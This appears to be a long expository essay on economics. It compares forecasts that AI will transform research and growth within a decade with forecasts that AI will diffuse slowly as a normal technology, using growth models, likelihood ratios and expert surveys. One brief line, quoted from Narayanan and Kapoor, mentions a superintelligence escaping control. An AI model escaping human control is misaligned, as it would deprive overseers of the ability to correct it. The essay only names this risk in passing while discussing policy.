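# Testable predictions that separate transformative-AI forecasts from normal-technology forecasts

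## The two forecasts, and what would count as a test between them

Forecasters of the economic effects of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree above all about speed. The transformative-AI forecast is that AI will automate most research and invention, probably within about a decade, and so accelerate technological progress and economic growth far beyond past rates. The normal-technology forecast is that AI's effects will unfold over decades, as those of electricity and the internet did, because adoption and institutional change will set the pace, however capable AI systems become in that time.

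Both forecasts have a founding text from April 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025) predicts that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), coincidentally published two weeks later, argues that transformative effects will take decades to arrive. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied later that year in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor then restated their position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025).

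The best policy depends on which forecast is right, since a measure that suits one future can do harm in the other. Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted by Alexander, give the example of open-source AI, which would help society govern a normal technology but could help a superintelligence escape control.

### AI that improves AI

Kokotajlo and his co-authors base their forecast on a feedback loop inside the AI companies. Researchers use AI systems to develop better ones, which then take over more of the research. This is usually called recursive self-improvement. It is one case of invention automation, in which AI produces new ideas and technologies, including better AI, with little human labour. The technology writer Steve Newman describes part of the scenario in *Lab vs. Life* (2025), an analysis that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft. In that part, a large number of superhuman AI researchers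 monitor training experiments closely, stop the poor ones early and give the freed computing power to the promising ones.

Such a loop speeds up most near its end. The reason is bottlenecks: a bottleneck is a step that AI does not speed up and that therefore limits the speed of the whole process. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the size of the effect. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole process runs faster by a factor of

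1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Research uplift is how many times faster research progresses with AI than it would without it. If AI does its share of the work a hundred times faster than people would, the uplift is about nine when AI does 90% of the work, about fifty when it does 99%, and a hundred only when it does all of it. Newman also uses Amdahl's law in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025). In his slow scenario, the AI companies use AI wherever they can, but it speeds up the people who look for conceptual breakthroughs by only a factor of two.

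Alexander expects the self-improvement loop to start 2 to 10 years from 2025, and he does not think slow adoption elsewhere would delay it. The adopters that matter most in *AI 2027* are the AI companies, the government and the military. The companies come first because they face little regulation, know how to use AI, and have nothing in particular stopping them from using their latest model immediately. Once they have superintelligence, Alexander argues, it can help them with the remaining obstacles, including bureaucracies. None of this requires a sudden jump, because progress can be continuous and still very steep, which he illustrates with the face of Mount Everest.

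### Four stages from invention to effect

Narayanan and Kapoor look at what happens after the research, and they divide the path from a discovery to its effect on society into four stages. In a World Bank talk with the same title as their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives each stage an example, a way to measure it and a set of speed limits.

| Stage | Example | Measure | Speed limits |
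|---|---|---|---|
| Invention (methods and capabilities) | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herd around popular ideas |
| Product development | An AI code editor | Uplift studies | The last mile; capability without reliability |
| Early adoption | Individuals who make simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisational change; laws and norms |

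An AI system can do very well on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, without being much use to anybody. As Narayanan points out, language models pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's job is not answering exam questions. Product development has to turn good test performance into usefulness, which is hard. For example, the software company Epic's hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests, but in real hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and swamped physicians with false alerts.

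Early adoption depends on individuals, who need time to learn what a product is good for, while adaptation often depends on many people acting together, which makes it far less predictable. Narayanan compares this to the electrification of factories, where the gains required reorganising the business. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

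Early adoption and adaptation together make up diffusion, the spread of a technology into regular, productive use, along with the changes in workflow, organisation and law that this requires. Surveys can measure the breadth of adoption, which is the share of people or firms that use AI at all. Its depth, meaning how much of their work AI does, is harder to measure. The main economic indicators for the last stage are labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, and total factor productivity (TFP), which is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain.

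The four stages form a loop, because developers need to learn from real use before they can improve the next version. Newman compares AlphaZero, a game-playing program, with self-driving cars. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human in history after three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars have taken about two decades, because each improvement must be shown to work in field trials, which then supply the data for the next. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the most important applications to develop more like self-driving cars.

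Alexander reasonably replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the two decades reflect how poorly AI systems have so far learned from limited data. Nobody has shown that this will continue. If their data efficiency (how much a system learns from each example) reaches or exceeds the human level, the need for real-world feedback would no longer slow their learning much, though the limits from laws and organisations would remain.

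### Likelihood ratios

An observation helps to decide between the forecasts only if it is much more probable under one of them than under the other. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

likelihood ratio = P(observation | transformative-AI forecast) / P(observation | normal-technology forecast).

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs on new evidence, then multiplies the old odds between the forecasts by the ratio to get the new odds. A ratio of one leaves the odds unchanged. A separating prediction is one to which the two forecasts give clearly different probabilities.

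Suppose, as an invented example, that an observer thinks the two forecasts equally likely. One prediction is that, before a set date, some AI company will make three years' worth of ordinary research progress in a single year. She gives this a 30% chance under the transformative-AI forecast and a 3% chance under the normal-technology forecast. If it happens, the ratio is ten, and her confidence in the transformative-AI forecast rises from 50% to 91%. If the date passes without it, the ratio is 70/97, or about 0.72, and her confidence falls only to 42%.

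Real tests will often be lopsided in the same way, because forecasters of transformative AI spread their probability over many years. In late 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for human-level AI across the board was 2030, Thomas Larsen's was 2033 and Eli Lifland's was 2035. All three co-wrote *AI 2027* and had since moved their dates two to four years later. Larsen and Lifland already think it more likely than not that 2030 will pass without human-level AI across the board.

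If both camps gave an event a 5% chance, the likelihood ratio is one, so the event doesn't favor either forecast, however surprising it is. Multiplying likelihood ratios as if results were independent overcounts the evidence when those results share a cause. If one new training method raises ten benchmark scores, the increases are closer to one observation than to ten.

### The failed search for near-term disagreements

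In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, hosted a workshop that Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended. They spent two days looking for near-term disagreements that each side held strongly and found none, which surprised all of them. Carlini then brought the two groups of authors together to write down what they agreed on, and Asterisk published the result in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

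*When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, illustrates the difficulty. It is CSET's report on a workshop it held that same month, very likely the same workshop. AI systems are now an integral part of the research pipeline at leading AI companies. Some observers take this as evidence that full automation of AI research is on the way, while others see an ordinary extension of the software tools that researchers have always used. The fact is undisputed and fits both readings, so its likelihood ratio is close to one.

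The joint essay centers on strong artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its authors define as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, as well or better, faster and cheaper. They agree that before strong AGI, AI is a normal technology. When AI takes over a task, the people who did it will probably be able to switch to another one. When AI takes over part of AI research, something else becomes the bottleneck, so research accelerates, but not dramatically. Industries hand over tasks to AI slowly, as they come to trust the systems and build workflows around them.

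They also agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade. By definition, it would be better than people at moving on to new tasks, so workers whose tasks were automated could no longer rely on moving to new ones, as they usually have.

The camps disagree about whether this will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor regard strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment. They think nobody can build it in a laboratory by making language models larger, because it would require long interaction with the real world, which limits the pace of progress. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland see present systems as forerunners of strong AGI. They expect continuous progress that accelerates dramatically once AI fully automates AI research, and they think this will more likely than not happen within a decade.

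This agreement makes the forecasts hard to test, because both sides expect much the same things during most of the period when a test would be useful. Benchmarks are of little help, since both camps think that AI may soon outscore experts on most of the existing ones. They still disagree about how much such scores matter. Narayanan and Kapoor think that benchmarks measure real work badly. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap between benchmarks and real work but considers it smaller, and counts some benchmarks of AI research tasks as important evidence of how close automation is. Adoption data have a different problem, because the camps disagree even about how fast people are taking up AI today.

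In a footnote to the joint essay in Asterisk, the *AI 2027* authors write that AI would gradually stop being a normal technology as it approaches strong AGI. They add that this might happen somewhat before the first strong AGI exists, especially if AI spends a long time at top human level in most jobs but not all. The forecasts should diverge in that interval, while there is still time to act on the difference. Both groups of authors called for metrics that would distinguish the two futures in advance, and said they were working on some together.

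### What could count against the normal-technology view

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that news about AI capabilities should not move anyone towards or away from their view, because they expect AI's effects to be slow "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They therefore found it strange that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users. They grant that their thesis looks "almost tautological" to many readers, and say its core is a causal account of how technology affects society rather than any particular effect. When asked what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would be pretty much like 2025. They decline to offer a scenario for 2035 or 2045.

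It is fair to ask what the normal-technology view rules out. Alexander complains that he could not get a date or a probability from its proponents. He had to guess a timeline from their analogy with the interval between industrialisation and electrification, which he puts at 50 to 100 years.

The normal-technology view does rule some things out, most clearly strong AGI within a decade. The joint essay concedes that the view would have failed or stopped being useful if that happened. This test would come very late, and Narayanan and Kapoor have also argued that people will not necessarily know that AGI exists even after somebody has built it.

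Recursive self-improvement is a more useful test because it would come earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think it would lead to superintelligence, because a better technical design cannot remove bottlenecks outside the system. In 2025 they also thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. But they acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if it arrives.

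That admission is hard to reconcile with their rule about capability news. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that their view has a 40% chance of being wrong if recursive self-improvement happens and a 10% chance if it does not. If some piece of news raises the probability of recursive self-improvement from 20% to 40%, the probability that they are wrong must rise from 16% to 22%. This is a modest increase, and an ordinary product release would cause almost none. But since they say they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens, evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research is relevant to their view.

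Narayanan and Kapoor expected automation to play a gradually larger role in AI development, so a rising share of research tasks done by AI is consistent with what they wrote. The evidence that would separate the forecasts is how much this automation speeds up AI development. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, makes the same distinction in an August 2026 report. It finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, and treats how much acceleration would follow as a separate question.

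Researchers and commentators disagree about how to measure the speed of research. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor observed that the number of machine-learning papers was doubling in less than two years, but doubted that this meant much. They preferred to ask how often new ideas displace the central ones, and noted that a single design, the transformer, had dominated for most of a decade. Alexander read this as a concession that research was moving fast. A reader objected in the comments that they had not conceded this, and the AI Futures Project replied with a different measure, the efficiency of AI for a fixed amount of computing power, which doubles roughly every year. That measure is better for this purpose because it tracks what the research delivers and would show an acceleration whether or not the transformer was replaced.

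Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple software tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Alexander sees no reason why the limit of the possible should lie exactly at the best human performance, which in forecasting has risen several times since the 1980s. If a fair test showed either prediction to be wrong, that would weaken their argument that there is little room for superintelligence above human ability, but their account of slow diffusion could still be right.

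That account depends on the claim that more capable AI does not by itself remove the barriers to diffusion. Testing this claim requires a field where AI is already good enough that missing capability can't explain slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor's Holistic Agent Leaderboard could identify such fields. They plan to turn it into a warning system for when AI agents cross the threshold for transformative effects in a given domain. They regard these thresholds as necessary but not always sufficient for such effects, and they accept that crossing them would test their thesis much more severely. If AI came into widespread, productive use within a year or two of crossing the threshold in a heavily regulated field where errors have serious consequences, it would be hard to keep calling the technology normal.

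A ten-year delay in adoption would support the normal-technology forecast, but it would weaken *AI 2027* less than one might think, because the research loop needs adoption only inside a few AI companies. Newman argued early in 2025 that inertia and red tape elsewhere are not necessarily evidence of slow progress towards AGI, so long as they do not obstruct the development of AI itself. If AI did nearly all the research at a leading company and progress there continued at its old rate, that would count against the transformative-AI forecast. Newman thought the effect of AI on AI research was probably the most important indicator, but he was not sure that anyone outside the leading companies would be able to see it.

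## What growth models predict for productivity

Economists have built growth models that fit each forecast. Some add up the savings from using AI to make existing work cheaper, and predict from a few hundredths of a percentage point to a few percentage points of extra growth a year. Others assume that AI also does research, so that higher output funds more invention, and these allow growth of 18% or even 30% a year.

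### Adding up the savings

Most estimates of the savings rely on Hulten's theorem, a result from growth accounting. The economist Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied it to AI:

TFP gain ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks.

If an economy spends 100 to produce its output, including 5 on bookkeeping, and AI makes bookkeeping 20% cheaper, the same output now costs 99. TFP has risen by about 1%, which is 5% × 20%. More generally, if task *i* takes a share *sᵢ* of total cost and its cost *cᵢ* changes slightly, TFP changes by −Σ *sᵢ* · d ln *cᵢ*. The formula doesn't depend on how essential bookkeeping is, because firms that minimise their costs have already balanced their spending across tasks, so a small reshuffle gains them nothing beyond the direct saving. This holds only for small changes.

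Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, go through the four inputs to Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity. Tasks exposed to AI make up 19.9% of GDP. Using AI is profitable for 23% of them, a figure from a study of computer vision, so AI affects 4.6% of the economy. Two early experiments, on call-centre work and writing, give an average labour saving of 27%. Labour makes up 57% of the cost of the exposed tasks, so their total cost falls by 15.4%. Multiplying 0.046 by 0.154 gives a productivity gain of 0.71% over ten years.

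Acemoglu's draft of April 2024 estimates that AI will raise productivity by 0.71% over a decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes this estimate and comments that 0.71 points *a year* would have been plausible. Acemoglu lowers the estimate to under 0.55% for the decade because many of the remaining tasks depend on context and offer no objective measure of success for AI to learn from.

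*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) uses the same formula and estimates a gain of about 20% over ten years. Merali gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers short professional tasks, and randomly assigned each person one of 13 language models or no AI. The fee per task was fixed, and those with AI earned 81% more base pay per minute because they worked faster. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by a further 8%. Merali extended this trend five years, to the midpoint of the ten-year forecast, which gave a productivity gain of 175% on exposed tasks.

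| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Merali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 19.9% |
| Share of exposed tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 100% |
| Labour saving or productivity gain | 27% | 40% | 175.1% |
| Labour's share of cost | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 19.9% |

Merali's result is 28 times Acemoglu's. The largest factor, 4.3, comes from assuming that AI is profitable to use on every exposed task, because running a model costs so little compared with a professional's wage. The larger effect in the experiment contributes a factor of 3.0, and extrapolating progress contributes 2.2.

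The 175% also needs correcting, because Hulten's formula uses a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100%. Someone who is 175% more productive needs 36% of the old time, a saving of 64%. The formula then gives 7.2% over ten years, or about 0.7 points a year. Acemoglu's 27% may need the same correction, but the effect is small because a 27% productivity gain is a 21% saving. Even if AI did all the exposed labour for free, the formula would give only 11% (19.9% × 57%).

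For changes this large, though, the formula is no longer reliable. The gain depends on how much more of the cheaper work people buy. In a standard model with Merali's inputs, it is about 8% if the mix of tasks stays fixed and about 12% if the exposed tasks keep their share of spending. It reaches 20% only if that share more than doubles.

### Which inputs anyone can observe

Exposure is a judgement about what AI could do, so measurement can't settle it, and published figures run from 18.5% to 68%. Multiplying exposure by the share of exposed tasks where AI is profitable gives the share of the economy's work that AI actually affects, which data on the depth of adoption could in principle measure. Acemoglu's inputs put this share at 4.6% within ten years, Merali's at 20% and Aghion and Bunel's at 30%. If AI were saving costs on a tenth of all work by 2030, Acemoglu's productivity estimate would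 be too low unless the average saving on that work were below about 7%, less than half of the 15.4% he assumed.

Acemoglu's estimate that AI would be cost-effective for 23% of exposed tasks was likely to go out of date because, as Aghion and Bunel point out, it describes computer vision at current costs and assumes that AI gets no cheaper for a decade. The study behind the estimate also projected that if costs fell by 22% a year, in line with the recent decline in computing costs, AI would be cost-effective for about half of exposed tasks within ten years. At 50% a year, the share would be about 80%.

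Researchers can test Merali's estimate of 8% a year by repeating the experiment with newer models. The estimate is fragile, since the yearly improvement on tasks that required several steps with outside tools was about 5% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Merali's participants used plain chatbots with little access to tools, so this result may understate how much current systems help with such work.

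On the experiment's analytical tasks, graders gave the best models working alone more than 6 points out of 7. People who used those same models scored about 4.3, no better than people with weak ones, because they made good drafts worse. Higher quality would therefore reach the economy only if people learned to use the models better, which would be ordinary diffusion, or if firms let the models work alone, which would be a move towards the full automation in the transformative-AI forecast.

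### The middle estimates, in three different units

Aghion and Bunel's central estimate is that total factor productivity will grow by 0.68 percentage points a year, within a range of 0.07 to 1.24. They reach it mostly by raising exposure to 60%, a figure based on the abilities a job requires rather than its tasks.

Economists at the OECD added a model of how industries buy from one another, and estimated in 2024 that AI would raise annual growth in total factor productivity (TFP) by 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points. An update, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), projects gains of up to 0.9 points using 65 American industries, with the largest gains in knowledge-intensive services and the smallest in manual work.

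The OECD also estimates 0.4 to 1.3 points a year, but for labour productivity. A rise in TFP makes new equipment more profitable, so firms invest more and output per hour rises further. In standard growth models, labour productivity eventually rises by the TFP gain divided by labour's share of income. Acemoglu's 0.07 then becomes about 0.12, the figure Haskel and Corrado give for him at the bottom of a range of labour-productivity forecasts. The top of that range is a 2023 forecast of 3.5 points. Haskel and his co-authors' own central estimate is up to 1 point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe, according to the abstract of a talk at the Canadian institute MS2Discovery.

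GDP differs again because it also rises when people work more hours or companies build data centres. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AI to make productivity and GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075. These are cumulative gains rather than annual growth rates, so the first amounts to roughly 0.15 percentage points of extra growth a year.

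Aghion and Bunel based a second estimate on history, and it is the best available guide to how a normal technology would affect productivity statistics. Labour productivity in Europe grew by 1.8% a year before the First World War, by 3.1% between 1921 and 1932 as factories adopted electricity, and by 1.4% for the rest of the 1930s. In the United States, it grew by 1.4% a year before the information technology boom, by 2.2% from 1996 to 2007, and by 1% in the decade after. If AI repeats either wave, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to annual growth for about a decade, and then the extra growth will stop.

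A productivity boom would be consistent with the normal-technology forecast. An extra percentage point of growth a year would refute Acemoglu's estimate, but electricity raised growth by about that much.

### When AI produces ideas

Aghion and Bunel deliberately leave out AI's effect on research, which they think would raise growth permanently by an amount that is hard to quantify. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Acemoglu mainly for leaving out the same effect. It argues that even a mild change, such as more fields advancing through computing-intensive methods, could double productivity growth.

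Baily, Kane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve, find suggestive evidence that generative AI is an "invention in the method of invention", a technology that makes research more efficient. They expect it to raise labour productivity growth for longer than an ordinary innovation, whose effect on growth ends once its market is saturated.

A far larger change becomes possible if AI can replace the researchers. In the usual models, new ideas come from people, and ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. No investment can produce more people, so long-run growth depends on how fast the population grows. Once machines can do the research, an economy can buy more of it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, put this into two equations:

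*Y* = *A* · *K*^β

(1/*A*) · d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(−φ) · *I*^λ

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital (which now includes the machines that do people's work), *A* is the level of technology and *I* is spending on research. The exponent φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra research spending speeds up technological progress. Growth accelerates if β + λ/φ is greater than 1.

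For example, suppose β is 1, so that twice as many factories, computers and AI workers make twice as much. Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/φ to be about 0.32, from a study of American productivity. Doubling research spending then eventually raises technology by a factor of 2^0.32, or 1.25, so doubling everything multiplies output by 2.5. Because output grows more than inputs, each doubling arrives sooner than the last. If β were only 0.6, doubling everything would multiply output by 1.9, and the doublings would not speed up.

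Erdil and Besiroglu argue that growth could be explosive even without new ideas, if AI workers are cheap enough to build. They calculate that an economy would grow 30% a year if an AI worker cost $15,000 and the economy saved about a fifth of its income, as Western countries have done in the past. The $15,000 figure depends on a guess about how much computation the human brain performs. If the brain performs as much as the highest estimates suggest, explosive growth looked unlikely at 2023 hardware prices, though Erdil and Besiroglu expect those prices to fall.

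"Explosive Growth from AI Automation: A Review of the Arguments" defines explosive growth as a year in which world output is at least 30% above its previous peak. It puts the odds of widespread automation followed by such growth at about even by 2100. This forecast is hard to test in the near term because someone could hold it and still expect nothing unusual before 2050.

Karger and colleagues report that Anton Korinek, another economist, has modelled an economy after human-level AI in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year. That figure too applies only if human-level AI arrives, and it is not tied to a date.

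Epoch AI, the research institute where Erdil and Besiroglu worked, later built a simulator, *GATE* (2025). In the model, investment buys computing power and better algorithms, which let AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks. This raises output, which funds more investment. Users set the assumptions, including how much computation full automation requires and how quickly factories can expand, so GATE's growth rates and dates are only as reliable as those assumptions. The model leaves out AI's effect on research outside AI. Its builders concede that this may make its results too conservative, but including the effect would often produce growth that reaches infinity in finite time, which their method can't handle.

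The prediction of infinite output is a sign that the equations are being used outside the range where anyone has tested them, as Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge. Their equations still give a good reason to expect growth to accelerate if machines can do nearly all work, but they don't predict when machines will be able to.

### The slowest task

The main objection concerns the few tasks left unautomated. Many tasks complement each other, so the slowest one limits output. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2018 that growth can stay limited even when automation is almost complete. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Charles Jones has since stressed that such "weak links" hold back growth in both goods and ideas.

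Suppose that making a product requires ten tasks in fixed proportions and that ten workers do one each. AI then takes over nine of the tasks at no cost. If all the workers can move to the tenth task, output rises tenfold, but it can't rise further however good AI becomes at the other nine. If the tenth task requires a licence that only one worker holds, output doesn't rise at all.

With free movement of workers, this is Amdahl's law for a whole economy. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the limit is high and that real economies are more flexible than the example. If a share *f* of tasks stays with people and AI work on the rest is unlimited, their model multiplies output by

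*f*^((1−ρ)/ρ).

The number ρ is negative and measures how poorly tasks substitute for one another. If *f* is the share of tasks left to people, output grows by a factor that approaches 1/*f*, the rigid case, as ρ becomes more negative. At ρ = −1, plentiful machine work partly makes up for scarce human work, and the factor is 1/*f*². Output then rises a hundredfold if a tenth of tasks are left to people. If a quarter are left, it rises sixteenfold, compared with fourfold in the rigid case.

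I put less weight on the hundredfold figure than on the tenfold one because the evidence for ρ is indirect.

Estimates of how easily American firms substitute capital for labour imply a ρ between −1.2 and −0.14, but individual tasks may be harder to substitute for one another than capital is for labour. Erdil and Besiroglu name other weaknesses: nobody has good information about *f*, and AI work will not be unlimited. If AI supplied only nine times the old input on each task, output could rise no more than about tenfold, even with full automation.

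The annual growth rate depends on how quickly output rises as well as how much. A hundredfold rise in output amounts to 30% a year only if it is complete within about 17 years, and a tenfold rise over fifty years is less than 5% a year. Someone who accepts every number in the reply can therefore still hold the normal-technology forecast if they expect adoption to take decades.

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that regulation could impose such a delay, because the rewards for adopting AI would be so large. They cite England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but failed to stop the smuggling and had repealed the bans by the 1840s. This example shows only that people can evade bans, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly that learning and reorganisation take time even when everybody favours adoption.

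It is still unclear whether bottlenecks within research would prevent runaway growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a 2026 model of linked fields of innovation in which growth can run away despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

### Where the predictions overlap

The cost-saving models overlap heavily. Aghion and Bunel's range for TFP includes Acemoglu's estimate, both OECD estimates and Merali's corrected estimate. For labour productivity, most estimates lie between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year. No estimates fall between 3.5 points, the top of Haskel and Corrado's range, and 18%, the lowest figure from models that assume human-level AI. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, attribute this gap largely to that assumption, because AI researchers expect human-level AI and most economists do not, and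 the low estimates are based only on the abilities of recent models.

An extra percentage point of productivity growth before 2030 would have a likelihood ratio close to one, since both camps expect AI to behave like a normal technology until it approaches strong AGI. Several years of American GDP growth above 5.5%, outside a recovery from a slump, would separate them. Official and private forecasters expect about 2% a year, and even the highest cost-saving estimate would not raise that above 5.5%. Growth that speeds up from year to year would also point to automated research, since the boost from adopting AI fades once firms have adopted it.

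| Model | Measure | Yearly figure | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP | +0.07 points | Ten years |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | Productivity and GDP | +0.15 points | To 2035 |
| OECD, 2024 | TFP | +0.25 to 0.6 points | Ten years |
| Filippucci and colleagues | TFP | Up to +0.9 points | Ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel, task formula | TFP | +0.68 points (0.07 to 1.24) | Ten years |
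| Merali, corrected to a cost saving | TFP | +0.7 points | Ten years |
| Merali, as published | TFP | +1.8 points | Ten years |
| OECD, 2025 | Labour productivity | +0.4 to 1.3 points | Ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel, past technologies | Labour productivity | +0.8 to 1.3 points | Ten years |
| Highest forecast in Haskel and Corrado | Labour productivity | +3.5 points | Ten years |
| Korinek | Productivity | Total growth above 18% | After human-level AI |
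| Erdil and Besiroglu | World output | Total growth of 30% or more | About even odds by 2100 |

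## What forecasters predict when surveyed

A growth model shows what follows from its assumptions, but not how likely they are to be true. Surveys at least show what informed people believe. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one between October 2025 and February 2026 that took about eight hours to answer. Karger and colleagues put the same questions to 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 employees of AI companies and 25 policy researchers), 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the American public.

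Participants gave overall forecasts, which reflect everything they believe about AI and the economy. They also gave forecasts that assumed one of three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030:

- Slow: AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and reviews scientific literature as well as a capable PhD student.
- Moderate: AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis drive anywhere people can.
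- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and shortens years of research to months or even days.

A capability counts only if AI matches people on cost and reliability. The scenarios leave adoption open, and Karger's team reminded participants that regulation, social norms and the work of integration could delay it. The rapid scenario is therefore close to the transformative-AI forecast of AI's capabilities, but it assumes nothing about how the economy responds.

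On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance of being the closest match to reality, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13% and the public gave it 18%. The chance that everything in the rapid description comes true by 2030 must be lower, because a scenario can be the closest match without being right in every detail.

### The medians for 2030 and 2050

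In each cell below, the first figure is the median overall forecast and the second is the median forecast if the rapid scenario happens. Growth rates are yearly averages for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. Labour-force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, is forecast for the start of 2030 and 2050.

| Group | GDP growth, 2030 | GDP growth, 2050 | TFP growth, 2030 | TFP growth, 2050 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
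|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% / 3.3% | 2.5% / 3.5% | 1.2% / 2.0% | 1.5% / 2.5% | 61.0% / 59.1% | 58.3% / 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% / 3.7% | 3.0% / 5.3% | 1.2% / 1.9% | 1.7% / 2.5% | 61.1% / 60.0% | 60.0% / 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.5% / 4.0% | 1.0% / 2.0% | 1.0% / 2.2% | 62.0% / 59.0% | 58.2% / 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% / 3.5% | 2.8% / 4.5% | 1.0% / 2.0% | 1.3% / 2.5% | 62.0% / 60.6% | 60.0% / 57.7% |

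Over the five years to 2025, GDP grew by 2.4% a year and total factor productivity by about 1.0%, and labor force participation was 62.6% in January 2025. The overall forecasts are therefore close to recent trends, even though economists think it more likely than not that AI will make at least moderate progress by 2030.

The median economist expects growth of 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighting those by the economists' probabilities for each scenario gives 2.5%, so an economist with these forecasts who became certain of the rapid scenario would raise her overall forecast by only 0.8 points.

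Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expects economic growth of no more than 3.5% a year in the late 2040s. The American economy grew about 4.1% a year between 1951 and 1973, and growth of 18% or more is possible in the models that assume human-level AI.

The reason economists gave most often was slow and uneven diffusion, with electricity, cars and personal computers as their examples. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. This is largely the normal-technology argument, applied to an AI that outperforms people at most things. Karger and colleagues found that the fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to bring major scientific breakthroughs before 2030. The economists therefore also disagreed about whether AI will automate invention, and most were sceptical.

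Economists expect the rapid scenario's effects to be most visible in jobs. Labor force participation of 55% in 2050 would be far lower than at any time since women entered the workforce in large numbers. Karger's team attribute roughly half of the fall, about 10 million jobs, to AI. They get this share by comparing the rapid scenario with the slow one, which is only an approximation because a world with rapid AI progress would also differ in other ways.

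Economists also forecast the share of working hours in which people use generative AI, which was an estimated 3.35% in 2024. They expect it to reach 10% by 2030 overall, with 8% in the slow scenario and 24% in the rapid one. By 2050 they expect 40% overall and 62% in the rapid scenario, where superforecasters expect only 33%. The rapid and slow forecasts for 2030 differ by a factor of three, so hours of AI-assisted work may show which scenario has arrived well before GDP does. These hours wouldn't show that growth had changed, since economists who expect people to use AI in a quarter of all working hours still expect growth of about 3%.

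### Who answered

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 121 (2.5%) took part. They weighted the economists' answers by experience and continent to match the people they had invited, which changed the results little. But this weighting cannot correct for any link between someone's opinion of AI and their willingness to spend a working day on a survey about it. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known people the team had sought out, which included Nobel laureates.

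The AI companies are the weakest part of the sample. The team listed about 2,200 of their employees, before removing duplicates, and 30 finished the survey. Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a blog post by one of the superforecasters who took part, raises the possibility that only the employees who had seen the least impact from AI were willing to take the time. Its author would have expected AI experts to forecast five or ten times as much growth for 2050 as they did. Nobody can check that explanation from the published answers, but a median from so few people is poor evidence of what AI companies believe.

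The survey's interface also prominently displayed past growth rates, and Karger's team concede that this may have moved forecasts closer to those rates. This could have affected all four groups, so their agreement on 2.4% or 2.5% is weaker evidence than four independent estimates would be.

### Disagreement about arrival and about effects

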